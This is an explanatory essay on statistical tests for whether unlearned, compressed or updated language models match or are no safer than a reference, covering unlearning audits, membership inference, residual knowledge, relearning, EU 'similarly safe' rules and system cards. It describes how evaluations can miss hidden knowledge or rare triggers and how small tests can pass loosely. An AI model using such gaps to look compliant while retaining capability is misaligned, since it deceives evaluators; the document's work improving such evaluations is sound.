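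Retrained models differ by much more than that. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) compared seven of the 410-million-parameter *PolyPythias* models, excluding the two outliers. These models differ only in their seeds. On 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large collection of training text, the divergence between models was about 0.1 bits per byte. If a token averages four bytes, that is about 0.28 nats per token, and the distance over 500 tokens is practically 1.

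This conversion is rough because Kishino and colleagues approximated the divergence from the probabilities of existing texts rather than texts the models generated. Even if the true divergence were a tenth as large, the distance would still be above 0.9. Two properly retrained models would therefore fail the test against each other, and an unlearned model that passed would be closer to its reference than a second retrained model is.

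Compressed models would fail too. Across 50 popular models, Kishino and colleagues found a median divergence of 0.44 bits per byte between each original and its 8-bit version.

### Distances that retrained models can pass

A tester can use a measure that does not grow with the length of the text, such as the average divergence per token. Developers often report this for compressed models, but it becomes infinite if the modified model gives zero probability to a token that the reference might produce. This can happen when a program keeps only the most likely tokens. A more robust measure is the total variation distance between the two models' next-token probabilities, averaged over all positions in a text. This average lies between 0 and 1, so a tester can again bound it to within 0.01 using 15,000 texts.

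Correlating the probabilities that the two models assign to the same tokens is a poor substitute for comparing their distributions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) gives two examples using negative log probabilities. Two untrained models that assign nearly equal probability to every token have almost the same distribution, but their small random deviations are uncorrelated. Two simple word-frequency models, one of which gives more weight to common words, have a correlation close to 1 although their distributions differ.

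Averaging over tokens can hide an important change. The first token of a response often determines whether the model refuses. Suppose the reference always refuses a certain request and the modified model always begins to comply, but both would continue a refusal identically once it had started. Over a refusal of 500 tokens, the models differ only at the first position, where they differ completely. The average distance is 1/500, or 0.002, so the modified model passes at a margin of 0.01. The tester therefore still needs to measure the refusal rate as a separate endpoint.

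For unlearning, the variation between retrained models is a better baseline than zero. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* measures this variation as the expected KL divergence between two models trained with different seeds. A tester could also compute the divergence between the unlearned model and retrained models, and require that it exceed the divergence among retrained models by less than a stated margin. If retrained models differ from each other by 0.28 nats per token on average and the unlearned model differs from them by 0.30, the excess is 0.02. Population bioequivalence for drugs uses the same idea, and Ribero's three-sample test also compares distances between groups of models.

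Five retrained models form ten pairs, but each model belongs to four of them, so the ten distances are not independent. The tester should therefore calculate the uncertainty from five models. A small excess doesn't show that the modified model has forgotten anything in particular. Still reciting one customer's address would hardly change an average over general text, so a claim of forgetting also needs endpoints based on the forget set.

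### Only the sampled prompts count

All of these tests compare responses to particular prompts. Gao and colleagues show this explicitly by including the probability of each prompt on both sides of their hypotheses. Price and colleagues repeated their comparison of vLLM and SGLang with five other prompts, including a history question, a coding task and an explanation in Chinese. The distance varied across prompts by about as much as the distance itself.

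How the tester draws her 15,000 texts therefore determines which prompts the result covers. If she samples 15,000 prompts at random from a described source and generates one response to each, the result holds for that source, but if she generates 600 responses to each of 25 prompts, it holds only for those 25. Generating more responses per prompt cannot make up for having few prompts, just as asking more questions cannot make up for having few training runs.

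Averaging over prompts also hides changes in how the model answers rare kinds of prompts. If one prompt in 100 concerns medicine, a complete change in the model's medical answers adds at most 0.01 to the distance. A tester who cares about medicine should run a separate test on a sample of medical prompts, with its own margin.

That works only for topics she can name. Suppose a model behaves completely differently on one prompt in 100,000, perhaps because the prompt contains an unusual phrase. This adds at most 0.00001 to the distance, and a random sample of 15,000 prompts has only a 14% chance of including at least one such prompt. Finding the difference requires deliberately searching for inputs that reveal it.

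## Audits that can refute a match and proofs that can bound a difference

Research on unlearning offers two ways to go beyond testing on random samples of prompts. A proof about the unlearning algorithm can limit the difference that any test could find between unlearned and retrained models, including tests nobody has thought of. An audit searches for a test that tells them apart.

### A margin for every test at once

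Let X be a random model from the population that repeated unlearning produces, and Y a random reference model. They are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr(X in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(Y in S) + δ,

and the same holds with X and Y exchanged. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, call an unlearning algorithm certified if it meets this condition for every forget set, with a reference algorithm that sees only the retain set.

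Every yes-or-no test corresponds to the set S of models that would get a "yes". Suppose δ is 0 and ε is 0.1, so e^ε is about 1.105. If 1% of retrained models would complete a certain customer's address correctly, then between 0.90% and 1.11% of unlearned models would do so. The same limits apply to any other outcome that has a 1% probability among retrained models, whether a tester checks it with one prompt, with a million prompts or by inspecting the weights.

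A positive δ allows rare exceptions. If δ is 0.01, an outcome that never occurs after retraining could occur in 1% of unlearned models. Researchers therefore choose tiny values, such as 0.00001.

The table shows what different values of ε allow when δ is 0. The last column is the best possible success rate for someone who sees one model and must guess whether it is unlearned or retrained, when both are equally likely.

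| ε | An outcome with probability 1% can rise to | Largest difference in any average score (points) | Best rate of correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.04% | 2 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 1.11% | 5 | 52.5% |
| 0.223 | 1.25% | 11 | 56% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 46 | 73% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99 | 99.3% |

ε acts as an equivalence margin on all endpoints at once. To keep every average score within 2 points, ε can be at most about 0.04. At ε = 0.223, the ratio of any two corresponding probabilities lies between 0.80 and 1.25, the usual equivalence limits for generic drugs, while at ε = 5 the guarantee rules out almost no differences.

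These averages are taken over repeated training and unlearning, so a single unlearned model can still differ a lot from a single retrained model. The reference also doesn't have to be ordinary retraining, so an algorithm that always returned an untrained network would qualify. A certificate is therefore of little use without evidence that the model still works.

### What the proofs assume

Testing cannot establish a guarantee that covers every possible test. Researchers instead derive such a guarantee from the steps of the algorithm, which usually has to add random noise.

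In the simplest case, a proof shows that the unlearned weights lie within some distance Δ of the retrained weights. The developer then adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. If she does the same to the retrained model, the largest difference that any test could find between the two is

2Φ(Δ/(2σ)) − 1,

where Φ is again the standard normal probability. If σ is ten times Δ, this is 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

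The hard part is to bound Δ for every forget set, and this is where convexity helps. A strongly convex loss, such as that of logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, has a single lowest point. Suppose no example's gradient is larger than G and the curvature is at least μ. Removing k of n examples then moves the lowest point by at most

kG / (μ(n − k)).

If G is 1, μ is 0.1 and 10 of the 10,010 examples are removed, the distance is at most 0.01, so adding noise of 0.1 to each weight is enough to meet the 4-point limit.

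The loss of a neural network has many low points, and removing a few examples can make training end at a different one. Sarmasarkar and colleagues note that most certified algorithms require a convex loss or a unique minimum, and that only a handful cover neural networks. They audited two of that handful.

Model clipping forces the weights into a ball of fixed radius and takes noisy training steps there. Any two models in the ball are at most twice the radius apart, whatever data they learned from, so the proof doesn't require a convex loss. After enough noisy steps, little of the original difference remains. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the retain set without noise, which cannot bring back information about the forget set.

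Rewind-to-delete returns to an earlier checkpoint, trains from there on the retain set and adds noise at the end. Its proof covers only full-batch training, in which every step uses all the data. Developers of large models train on small batches, so the proof would not apply to their models.

### Guessing what the model unlearned

An auditor tries to show that ε is larger than a developer claims. Sarmasarkar and colleagues let their auditor run training and unlearning any number of times. The auditor also knows the initial weights and the order of the training data, but not the other random choices.

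Their audit of four heuristic methods, which have no valid proof for neural networks, used a small classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes. It had four steps:

1. Set aside a pool of 4,500 images, a tenth of the training data.
2. Draw a random half of the pool, train a model on that half and the retain set, then unlearn the half.
3. From the unlearned model alone, label 1,500 images of the pool as "unlearned" and 1,500 as "never seen", and skip the rest.
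4. Count the correct labels, and average the count over ten runs.

The labels come from a membership inference attack, a procedure that predicts whether a model trained on an example. In 50 earlier runs, the auditor recorded the model's confidence in the right answer for every image in the pool. For each image, the auditor fitted one normal curve to the runs in which the model had learned and then unlearned the image, and another to the runs in which the model had never trained on it. During the audit, it checks which curve better fits the new model's confidence.

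If unlearning worked perfectly, the auditor could only guess, and half of its labels would be right. Sarmasarkar and colleagues convert a better score into a bound on ε by comparing models that unlearned different random halves. Each model should be within ε of the same reference, so any two should be within 2ε of each other. Any score can therefore be at most e^(2ε) times as likely as it would be under blind guessing.

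Let p be the average share of correct labels, r the number of labels per run and L the number of runs. At 95% confidence, their bound is then approximately

ε ≥ ½ × (r × K(p) − 3.0/L), where K(p) = ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The 3.0 is ln 20. For 3,000 labels and ten runs, this gives:

| Correct labels | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|
| 51% | 0.15 |
| 55% | 7.4 |
| 60% | 30 |
| 70% | 123 |

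The bounds are large because thousands of weak clues add up. An auditor whose guesses are right 55% of the time learns little about any single image, but luck alone would practically never produce that success rate over 3,000 images.

The conversion assumes that δ is 0, but methods that add normally distributed noise can offer guarantees only when δ is positive. Sarmasarkar and colleagues tried to extend their formula to positive δ and found that with thousands of labels, even a δ of 10^(−10) makes it useless. Comparing the auditor's scores on the two models directly avoids this problem. The reference model doesn't depend on which half the auditor drew, so an auditor testing it can do no better than blind guessing. The probability of reaching a preset score on the unlearned model is therefore at most e^ε times the probability of reaching it by guessing, plus δ.

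The probability of getting at least 60% of 3,000 labels right by guessing is at most about e^(−60). If the auditor reached 60% in all ten runs, we could say with 95% confidence that its true probability of reaching 60% in a single run is at least 74%. For any δ up to 0.01, ε would then have to be at least 60. This method also avoids the factor of one half.

### What the audit found

The table shows the published bounds for three of the heuristic methods. In the second column, the pool and the retain set come from mostly different classes. The third column is for a small language model trained on the lines of 300 Shakespeare roles, 33 of which made up the pool.

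| Method | CIFAR-100, random pool | CIFAR-100, separate classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian-based update | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.2 |

The Hessian-based method uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how the weights would have changed without the forget set, then adds noise. Its ε bound of 142.5 corresponds to about 71% correct labels. An ε that large lets any outcome become certain, so no useful guarantee can hold for these methods on CIFAR-100.

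The bounds can't be compared across columns. In the Shakespeare audit, the auditor labeled only 100 batches of text per run, so even a perfect score would have given a bound of about 34. The 16.1 for fine-tuning corresponds to about 88% correct labels, more than the 71% that gave 142.5 on CIFAR-100.

For model clipping, the bound was close to 0 at every setting, with certified ε up to 100,000. The certified and heuristic methods faced different audits, although Sarmasarkar and colleagues present this result as a sharp separation between them. For the certified methods, each run drew three batches from a pool of six batches of 750 images, so there were only 20 possible subsets. Even if the auditor had named the right subset in all 100 runs, the bound would have been about 3.2, so the audit could not have refuted any certificate with a larger ε.

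The different design was justified because certified methods limit the influence of each batch, so the auditor needs large batches to have any chance of detecting that influence. The observed bounds were close to 0, well below the ceiling, so the ceiling does not explain the whole contrast. Still, Koloskova and Koyejo also helped develop model clipping, so an audit by people with no stake in the method would be more convincing.

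### Why a low bound proves little

A high lower bound shows that ε is large, but a low one, like a nonsignificant result in an ordinary test, may mean either that the models are similar or that the auditor is too weak to detect a difference.

Some of the heuristic methods also had low bounds. One alternates ordinary training on the retain set with steps that raise the error on the forget set. On CIFAR-100 with separate classes, its bound was 0 when a forgetting step followed every training step, 18 when one followed every second step, and 66 when one followed every fourth. Neither the bound of 0 nor the bound of 0.2 for gradient ascent on Shakespeare came with a proof.

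Sarmasarkar and colleagues used small convex problems to test how much an auditor misses. The mathematics of these problems is simple enough that a good auditor should come close to the certified value. In one problem, the certified ε was 10 and the auditor's lower bound was 2.5. In another, the certified ε was 50 and the lower bound was 1.5, and for a logistic loss the bound was 0. The true ε lies between the lower bound and the certified value, so the gap could come from a loose proof or a weak auditor.

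Too few runs can also leave an audit unable to detect a difference. In a simpler audit, the auditor guesses which of two forget sets a model has unlearned, and the error rates are used to calculate a bound on ε. With ten runs, the bound was 0 even when the auditor made no mistakes, because the confidence intervals for the error rates were so wide.

An audit of this kind can also miss a mismatch unrelated to the forget set. It avoids the need for a retrained model by comparing unlearned models only with each other, so it would give a bound of 0 to a method that made every model output the same gibberish. A separate test of general performance can catch this failure.

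These audits also take a lot of computation. The CIFAR-100 audit of a heuristic method took 60 rounds of training and unlearning, and the design for certified methods takes 1,100. For a large language model, either would take far more computation than the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid. An audit like this can expose a bad method on small models, but it doesn't test the particular model a developer releases.

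### An attack score on which retraining gets zero

Many papers on unlearning report the raw success rate of a membership inference attack and treat a lower rate as better unlearning. But attacks also make mistakes on models retrained without the forget set. *SMI* (2026) tested several attacks on such models, where the right verdict was known. In one setting, the false-negative rate was about 13% for the three best attacks and 71% for the worst, compared with about 50% for random guessing. A raw attack score therefore depends on the attack and the chosen examples as well as on what the model retains.

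*Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024) proposes a swap test that removes this bias, an open problem that the 2023 NeurIPS unlearning competition had already highlighted. The tester takes two equal-sized sets of examples, A and B. She trains a model on the retain set and A, but not B, and then unlearns A. She then repeats the procedure with A and B swapped. In each run, an attack's advantage is the share of unlearned examples it labels as "trained on" minus the share of unseen examples it labels the same way. The tester averages the two signed advantages and takes the absolute value of the result.

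Suppose the images in A are easier, so that on a retrained model the attack labels 60% of A and 50% of B as "trained on". The advantage is 10 points when A is the forget set and −10 when B is, which averages to 0. Then suppose an unlearning method leaves traces that add 8 points to whichever set is the forget set. The advantages become 68 − 50 = 18 and 58 − 60 = −2, and the average is 8.

The biases cancel because A and B swap places exactly. Averaging over two random splits would not work as well. Tu and colleagues prove that if the splits overlap, an attack can achieve an advantage of 1 against any method, including retraining.

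Tu and colleagues tested the method on ResNet image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Their score is 1 minus the advantage of the best attack they tried, so 1 is perfect. Retraining scored 0.993, and selective synaptic dampening, the best of the unlearning methods, scored 0.888. Doing nothing scored 0.587, which on its own might suggest that more than half of the unlearning was done. The researchers attribute this score partly to weak attacks, all of which judge each image separately.

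They also connect the advantage with ε. For an (ε, δ)-certified method, it is at most

2 × (1 − (2 − 2δ)/(e^ε + 1)).

For an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 0, the bound on the advantage is 0.10. Above an ε of about 1.1, the bound exceeds 1 and tells us nothing, because an advantage can never be greater than 1. The experiment meant to confirm the result used ε values of 50, 150 and 600. Scores did fall as ε rose, but the bound did not limit the advantage at any of these values.

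The tester can use the advantage as an endpoint if she declares a margin, such as 5 points, and checks that the upper confidence limit for the average advantage is below it. The claim would then cover only the attacks she named.

### Telling an unlearned model from its mirror

Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, borrow a stricter standard from cryptography, defining unlearning through a game between a challenger and an adversary. The adversary chooses the training data, receives the original model and picks a forget set. The challenger then produces an unlearned model and a retrained one, called the mirror model, and gives the adversary both in random order. The adversary wins if it correctly identifies which model is which.

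A method achieves computational unlearning if no efficient adversary can win the game with probability more than negligibly above one half. In one version of the game the adversary sees the weights, and in the other it can only query the models.

Brimhall and colleagues played the game with ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, against three heuristic methods and one that its developers describe as certified. Their adversary used two scores. One was an ordinary membership inference score, and the other used KL divergence to measure how far each candidate's answers on slightly noisy forget images had moved from the original model's answers. Unlearned models tended to stay closer to the original than retrained models did.

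The adversary won more than 60% of the 128 games played at each size of forget set. It won every game when the forget set was a whole class of 5,000 images. In a separate experiment with 1,000 forgotten images, it also won every game against the certified method, at noise levels from 0.00001 to 0.1.

Unexpectedly, the heuristic methods often failed because their membership scores were too low. The methods had minimized these scores, usually leaving them below those of retrained models. A one-sided test that treats lower scores as better would have counted this as success.

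The certified method in these experiments is the Hessian-based one that Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited. They describe its proof as valid only for convex losses, whereas Brimhall and colleagues present the method as an extension to nonconvex networks. The two groups therefore disagree about whether a certificate ever applied. The adversary's perfect record doesn't resolve this disagreement, because the adversary relied on the original model, which (ε, δ)-indistinguishability does not give the observer.

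Brimhall and colleagues also prove that no deterministic unlearning method can pass if training is random. The adversary runs the method on the original model and sees which candidate is identical to the result. The definition is so strict that the adversary wins by recognizing the method's output, even if that output contains no information about the forget set. The tests by Ribero and colleagues that rejected properly retrained models had a similar flaw.

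Brimhall and colleagues suggest that the definition could be relaxed to allow the adversary a limited advantage, which amounts to a margin. A tester could then try to show that a named adversary wins fewer than 55% of games. If the adversary's true win rate is 50%, a test with 80% power needs about 620 games, each with a new unlearned model and a new mirror. Running that many games is feasible for small classifiers but not for large language models.

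### Slightly altered inputs

An unlearned model can match a retrained one on the forget set itself and still differ on inputs close to it. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, measured this for image classifiers. They made many copies of each forgotten image, each with a little random noise, and calculated

residual knowledge = (share of copies the unlearned model classifies correctly) / (share the retrained model classifies correctly).

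If the unlearned model gets 80 of 100 slightly changed copies of a forgotten image right and the retrained model gets 50, the ratio is 1.6. A ratio above 1 suggests that the unlearned model retains some information about the image. With changes of size 0.03, too small for a person to notice, more than 7% of the forgotten CIFAR-10 images showed residual knowledge.

A modified model can have residual knowledge even when its standard scores are close to the retrained model's. On a small version of CIFAR-10, one method differed from the retrained model by an average of 3.2 points on four scores, including accuracy on the forget set and resistance to a membership inference attack, but its residual knowledge ratio stayed above 1. On the full dataset, gradient ascent and selective synaptic dampening had ratios below 1 even without noise, which means they had suppressed answers that a retrained model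 would have given.

Hsu and colleagues argue that some disagreement is inevitable even for certified methods, but their proof is weaker than that claim suggests. It assumes that the two models agree on at most half of all possible inputs. For an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 0.00001, it also guarantees only about a 0.02% probability of disagreement near a given image. A certificate with a small ε also covers answers to altered inputs, because it covers every test.

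The 7% also lacks a baseline. Hsu and colleagues set the ratio for retraining to 1, the value for a retrained model compared with itself. Two separately retrained models would also disagree on some altered images, and a fair test would measure how many.

To use residual knowledge as an endpoint, a tester could require the share of altered copies that the unlearned model recognizes to be within a few percentage points, in either direction, of the average share for several retrained models. She should pool the copies from all images before comparing. If she instead averaged a separate ratio for each image, an image that the unlearned model recognizes in 40 copies and the retrained model in one would add a ratio of 40 to the average. For language models, rephrased questions could replace noisy images, though Hsu and colleagues consider the extension to generated text an open problem.

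### Traces inside the model

Two models can also give the same answers while representing the forgotten data differently. For each record, *RULER* (Cosma and Finke, 2026) computes the cosine similarity between the unlearned and retrained models' activations just before the output layer. The similarity is 1 if the activations point in the same direction. The paper's main measure, M₂, is the average similarity for the forget set minus the median similarity for the retain set. A negative value means the models' activations differ more on forgotten records than on retained ones.

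The experiments applied four unlearning methods to small networks trained on ten tabular datasets, with ten seeds each. The methods removed 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. On average, all four passed the usual checks on outputs. M₂ was negative in all 12 combinations of method and forget set size, and significantly negative in ten.

These differences were tiny, between 0.0008 and 0.0047, and depended on details of the analysis. When Cosma and Finke subtracted the mean similarity for the retain set instead of the median, only three of the 12 results were significant and five changed sign. When they trained the networks on small batches, as most developers do, M₂ became positive for three of the four methods. They found no exploitable risk for a classifier whose users see only its answers.

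The test here should be whether M₂ falls within a chosen margin around zero, not whether it differs significantly from zero. Cosma and Finke also computed M₂ for 450 pairs of retrained models, and the values centered on zero. A tester can use the spread of those values as a starting point for the margin and check that the original model, before any unlearning, falls outside it.

A second measure, M₄, doesn't need a retrained model. For each forgotten record, it finds the most similar retained record, then ranks that similarity among those computed the same way for the retained records. A rank of 0.50 is supposed to mean that the forgotten record doesn't stand out. In a network trained to classify faces by gender, photographs of the people to be forgotten had average ranks of 0.73 to 0.94 before unlearning. Gradient ascent and fine-tuning left them at 0.70 to 0.91, while a third method overshot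 0.50, reaching 0.24 on the smallest forget set.

But retraining would not always give an average rank of 0.50. On the tabular datasets, the ranks for retrained models differed from 0.50 about as much as the ranks for unlearned models did, because of how each dataset is structured. An equivalence test should therefore use the average rank for retrained models as its target, with limits above and below it.

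Zhang and colleagues test the forget set as a whole for traces of training. They split it into two random halves and use a kernel method related to MMD to measure how strongly the activations for one half depend on those for the other. Training on a set of examples tends to create such dependence. They then check whether the measured dependence is closer to the level for data the model was trained on or the level for data left out of training.

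In trials on retrained models, where the answer was known, accuracy depended heavily on the setting. The F1 score, which is 1 for perfect classification, was at least 0.97 with subsets of 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18, but fell as low as 0.45 with 400 images and a simpler network. As with the three-sample test, a model can be closer to one reference than to another without being close to either.

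### Faster relearning than the reference

Knowledge that is only hidden in a model may return after a little further training. Hsu and colleagues measured this by fine-tuning models on the forget set, half of the images in one CIFAR-10 class, until their loss on it was within 5% of the original model's.

| Model | Average gap from retraining on four scores (points) | Passes needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|
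| Retrained | 0 | 17.3 |
| NegGrad+ | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 20.7 | 7.3 |
| SCRUB | 4.8 | more than 30 |
| RURK | 2.7 | more than 30 |

NegGrad+, which raises the error on the forget set while training on the retain set, scored almost as well as any method on the ordinary measures. But its model relearned the forgotten images in one pass, while the retrained model needed about 17. RURK, Hsu and colleagues' own method, also trains the model to misclassify altered copies of the forgotten images. The RURK and SCRUB models had not relearned the images after 30 passes. Hsu and colleagues count slow relearning in their method's favor, but a model that learns certain images much more slowly than a retrained model doesn't match it either.

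The evidence is limited because each figure comes from three trials. For the retrained models, the standard deviation was 6.7 passes, so a 90% interval for their average runs from about 6 to 29. The figure of one pass for NegGrad+ is clearly below that range, but the 7.3 for selective synaptic dampening is within it.

A tester could use relearning speed as an endpoint by setting limits on the ratio between the numbers of training steps the unlearned and retrained models need. She would have to fix the learning rate, the relearning data and the target loss in advance, since each affects the count. She would also need a rule for models that never reach the target. Counting single steps would help to separate fast relearners, which all score 1 when whole passes through the data are counted.

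## Showing that a model is no more dangerous than its reference

An unlearned model can fail to match its reference by scoring too high or too low, but many safety claims concern only one direction. For example, it is acceptable for an updated model to give fewer harmful responses than its predecessor. For these claims, the developer only needs to show non-inferiority, which means that the modified model is not worse than the reference by more than the margin.

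The idea of testing for non-inferiority comes from drug trials such as those of ximelagatran. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) covers trials that use non-inferiority as evidence that a drug works, usually because a comparison with a placebo is not possible. A draft guideline from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) also covers the "non-inferiority of risk profiles", so the method applies to a drug's harms as well as its benefits.

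### One hypothesis instead of two

Let Δ be the modified model's true rate of harmful responses minus the reference's, and let m be the margin. The null hypothesis is Δ ≥ m, and the alternative is Δ < m. With d as the observed difference and SE as its standard error, the tester rejects the null hypothesis if

d + 1.645 × SE ≤ m.

This is one of the two tests in TOST. The lower end of the interval no longer matters. In the table below, the margin is 0.5 percentage points, and each model answers its own random sample of prompts.

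| Prompts per model | Reference rate | Modified rate | Upper limit for the difference (points) | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.5 | not shown |
| 10,000 | 2.0% | 2.1% | 0.43 | yes |
| 10,000 | 2.0% | 1.0% | −0.72 | yes |
| 100,000 | 2.0% | 2.3% | 0.41 | yes |

With 500 prompts, identical scores are weak evidence, because the modified model could still be 1.5 points worse. The model with a rate of 1.0% easily passes the non-inferiority test, although it would fail an equivalence test because it differs too much from its reference. The last model also passes, even though it is significantly more harmful than its reference, so a developer who reports non-inferiority should also report the difference.

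Showing that a modified model is no more dangerous than its reference takes less data than showing that the two match. A model with the same true rate as the reference can fail the one-sided test only by appearing too dangerous, so the sample-size formula uses z(1 − β) instead of z(1 − β/2). If both models have a true rate of 2%, a tester using a margin of 0.5 points and 80% power needs about 9,700 prompts per model instead of 13,400. If the modified model's true rate is 1.8% and the reference's is still 2%, she needs about 4,700.

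A model can pass a one-sided test by becoming useless, because a model that refuses every request never gives a harmful response. The developer therefore needs at least one more endpoint, such as the share of harmless requests that the model answers, with a limit on how far it may fall.

### When nothing harmful happens

Suppose a model gives no harmful responses to 3,000 prompts. The usual formula for the standard error then gives zero, so the confidence interval has no width. By the same formula, even a single harmless response would seem to prove that the model is perfectly safe.

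She should instead ask which rates are compatible with seeing nothing. If the true rate is p, the chance of no harmful responses to n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 3,000 prompts, she can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. The bound rises quickly if she sees even a few harmful responses:

| Harmful responses in 3,000 prompts | 95% upper bound on the rate |
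|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.35% |

A bound of one in a million would take about 3 million prompts without a single harmful response.

A test that allows no harmful responses also rejects many good models. If the limit is 0.1% and a model's true rate is 0.01%, the model has a 26% chance of failing a 3,000-prompt test by giving at least one harmful response. With 10,000 prompts, the test could allow up to four harmful responses, and the same model would pass more than 99% of the time.

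If neither model gives a harmful response to its 3,000 prompts, the modified model's rate of harmful responses is at most about 0.1%, so it can exceed the reference's rate by at most about 0.1 percentage points. But the ratio of the two rates could be anything. To show with 80% power that an equally safe model gives harmful responses less than twice as often as its reference, a tester needs about 26 harmful responses from each model. At a rate of 0.1%, that takes about 26,000 prompts per model.

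The bound holds only for prompts from the same source as those tried, so a bound from ordinary users' prompts doesn't cover prompts written to get harmful responses. Even for prompts from the same source, if the 3,000 trials consist of 30 prompts with 100 answers each, nearly 10% of the prompts in the source could reliably produce harmful responses without the tester seeing one. The bound also applies only to a single attempt. If each prompt succeeds 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success.

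### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU

Such claims now have legal consequences in the European Union. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security.

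Appendix 2 of that chapter (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*) lets a provider compare a new model with a "safe reference model" for a particular systemic risk. The reference must have gone through the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025. The provider must also know enough about the reference and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

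The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

1. The provider does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise.
2. On every relevant lightweight benchmark, the new model scores no higher than the reference, "within a negligible margin of error".
3. The provider knows of no differences between the models that could be expected to increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that it has increased.

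A provider that relies on this status for a given risk does not have to bring in independent external evaluators to assess that risk before release, or publish a summary of the model's safety report. The provider still has to justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

The condition on scores is rightly one-sided, because a less capable model poses no extra danger. It also has to hold on every benchmark, so the provider can't rely only on the favorable ones. But "within a negligible margin of error" is ambiguous. It could mean that the test must be precise enough to make its error negligible, which is close to what non-inferiority requires. Or it could mean that a provider may ignore any increase smaller than the test's margin of error, which would encourage small tests, because they have larger margins of error.

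Suppose the reference scores 40% on a biology benchmark and the new model scores 44%, with each model answering a different set of 200 questions. The standard error of the difference is 4.9 points, so the usual 95% margin of error is 9.7 points. A provider who ignores increases within that margin would count the new model as no more capable, even though the one-sided 95% upper limit for the difference is 12 points.

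A few lines later, the Code contains a better rule, which requires providers to account for measurement errors "by incorporating a sufficiently wide safety margin". If they subtract this margin from the allowed increase, a less precise test becomes harder to pass. With an allowed increase of 2 points and 200 questions per model, the new model would have to score about 34% or lower. With 5,000 questions per model, it could score up to about 40.4%. Read this way, the rule is a non-inferiority test, but the Code doesn't specify the allowed increase or the confidence level.

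The comparison must allow for small score increases that arise by chance. If two equally capable models are tested on ten independent benchmarks, the new one has only about a one in 1,000 chance of scoring no higher than the reference on all ten. The Code permits providers to disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that cause no material increase in risk. A margin based on harm is the right kind, but this provision doesn't require providers to set the margin before seeing the scores.

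The other two conditions are weaker because they depend on what the provider foresees or knows. A provider who looks less hard will know of fewer differences. The Code limits this problem by requiring providers to search for possible risks before the comparison and to run rigorous benchmark tests. Its examples of rigor include large enough samples and measures of statistical significance and power, but not a declared margin. The power approach that Schuirmann rejected also relies on sample size, significance and power.

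Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. But *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that providers still decide what "safe" means and what counts as a conclusive evaluation, and don't have to disclose these as decisions. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, providers' biology evaluations are hard to compare because their methods and baselines differ. The AI Office could reduce both problems by asking for the margin, the upper limit and the question-by-question results whenever a provider uses the exemption.

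### Results carried over in system cards

Developers also compare models in system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards at release. The evidence for similarity varies widely.

The strongest evidence that one product is no more dangerous than another is that both use the same model. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, it ran its automated alignment assessment on Mythos 5 and found a low level of misaligned behavior, similar to that of the earlier Opus 4.8. It concluded that Fable 5's level would be similar because the underlying model is the same. In the system card, Anthropic also applies Mythos 5's results on resisting malicious attacks to Fable 5.

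If the weights are identical, they don't need a statistical test. But users interact with a model through its safeguards and settings, which can differ between two products. A result for the bare model applies to the product only if the safeguards and settings don't make the measured behavior worse. The developer can check this by running the same few thousand prompts through both products.

The card for Claude Sonnet 5 contains a one-sided argument. Anthropic found the model less capable at cyber tasks than Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and gave it similar safeguards. If those safeguards are adequate for more capable models, they should be adequate for a less capable one. The argument holds only if the safeguards work equally well on the new model, which is more likely for a separate filter than for refusals that each model has to learn in training.

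Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 in biology tests and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic used the same biological safeguards as for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The shared weaknesses are useful evidence because they concern the abilities that matter for the decision. The phrase "differed only modestly" is less useful because it doesn't specify which model was more capable or how large the difference could be.

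The same card describes Opus 5.5's election integrity results as slightly lower than Opus 5's "but within the margin of error". The drop was therefore not statistically significant, but the true drop could still be large enough to matter. The card also reports clear regressions. For example, when run as an agent without its production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested.

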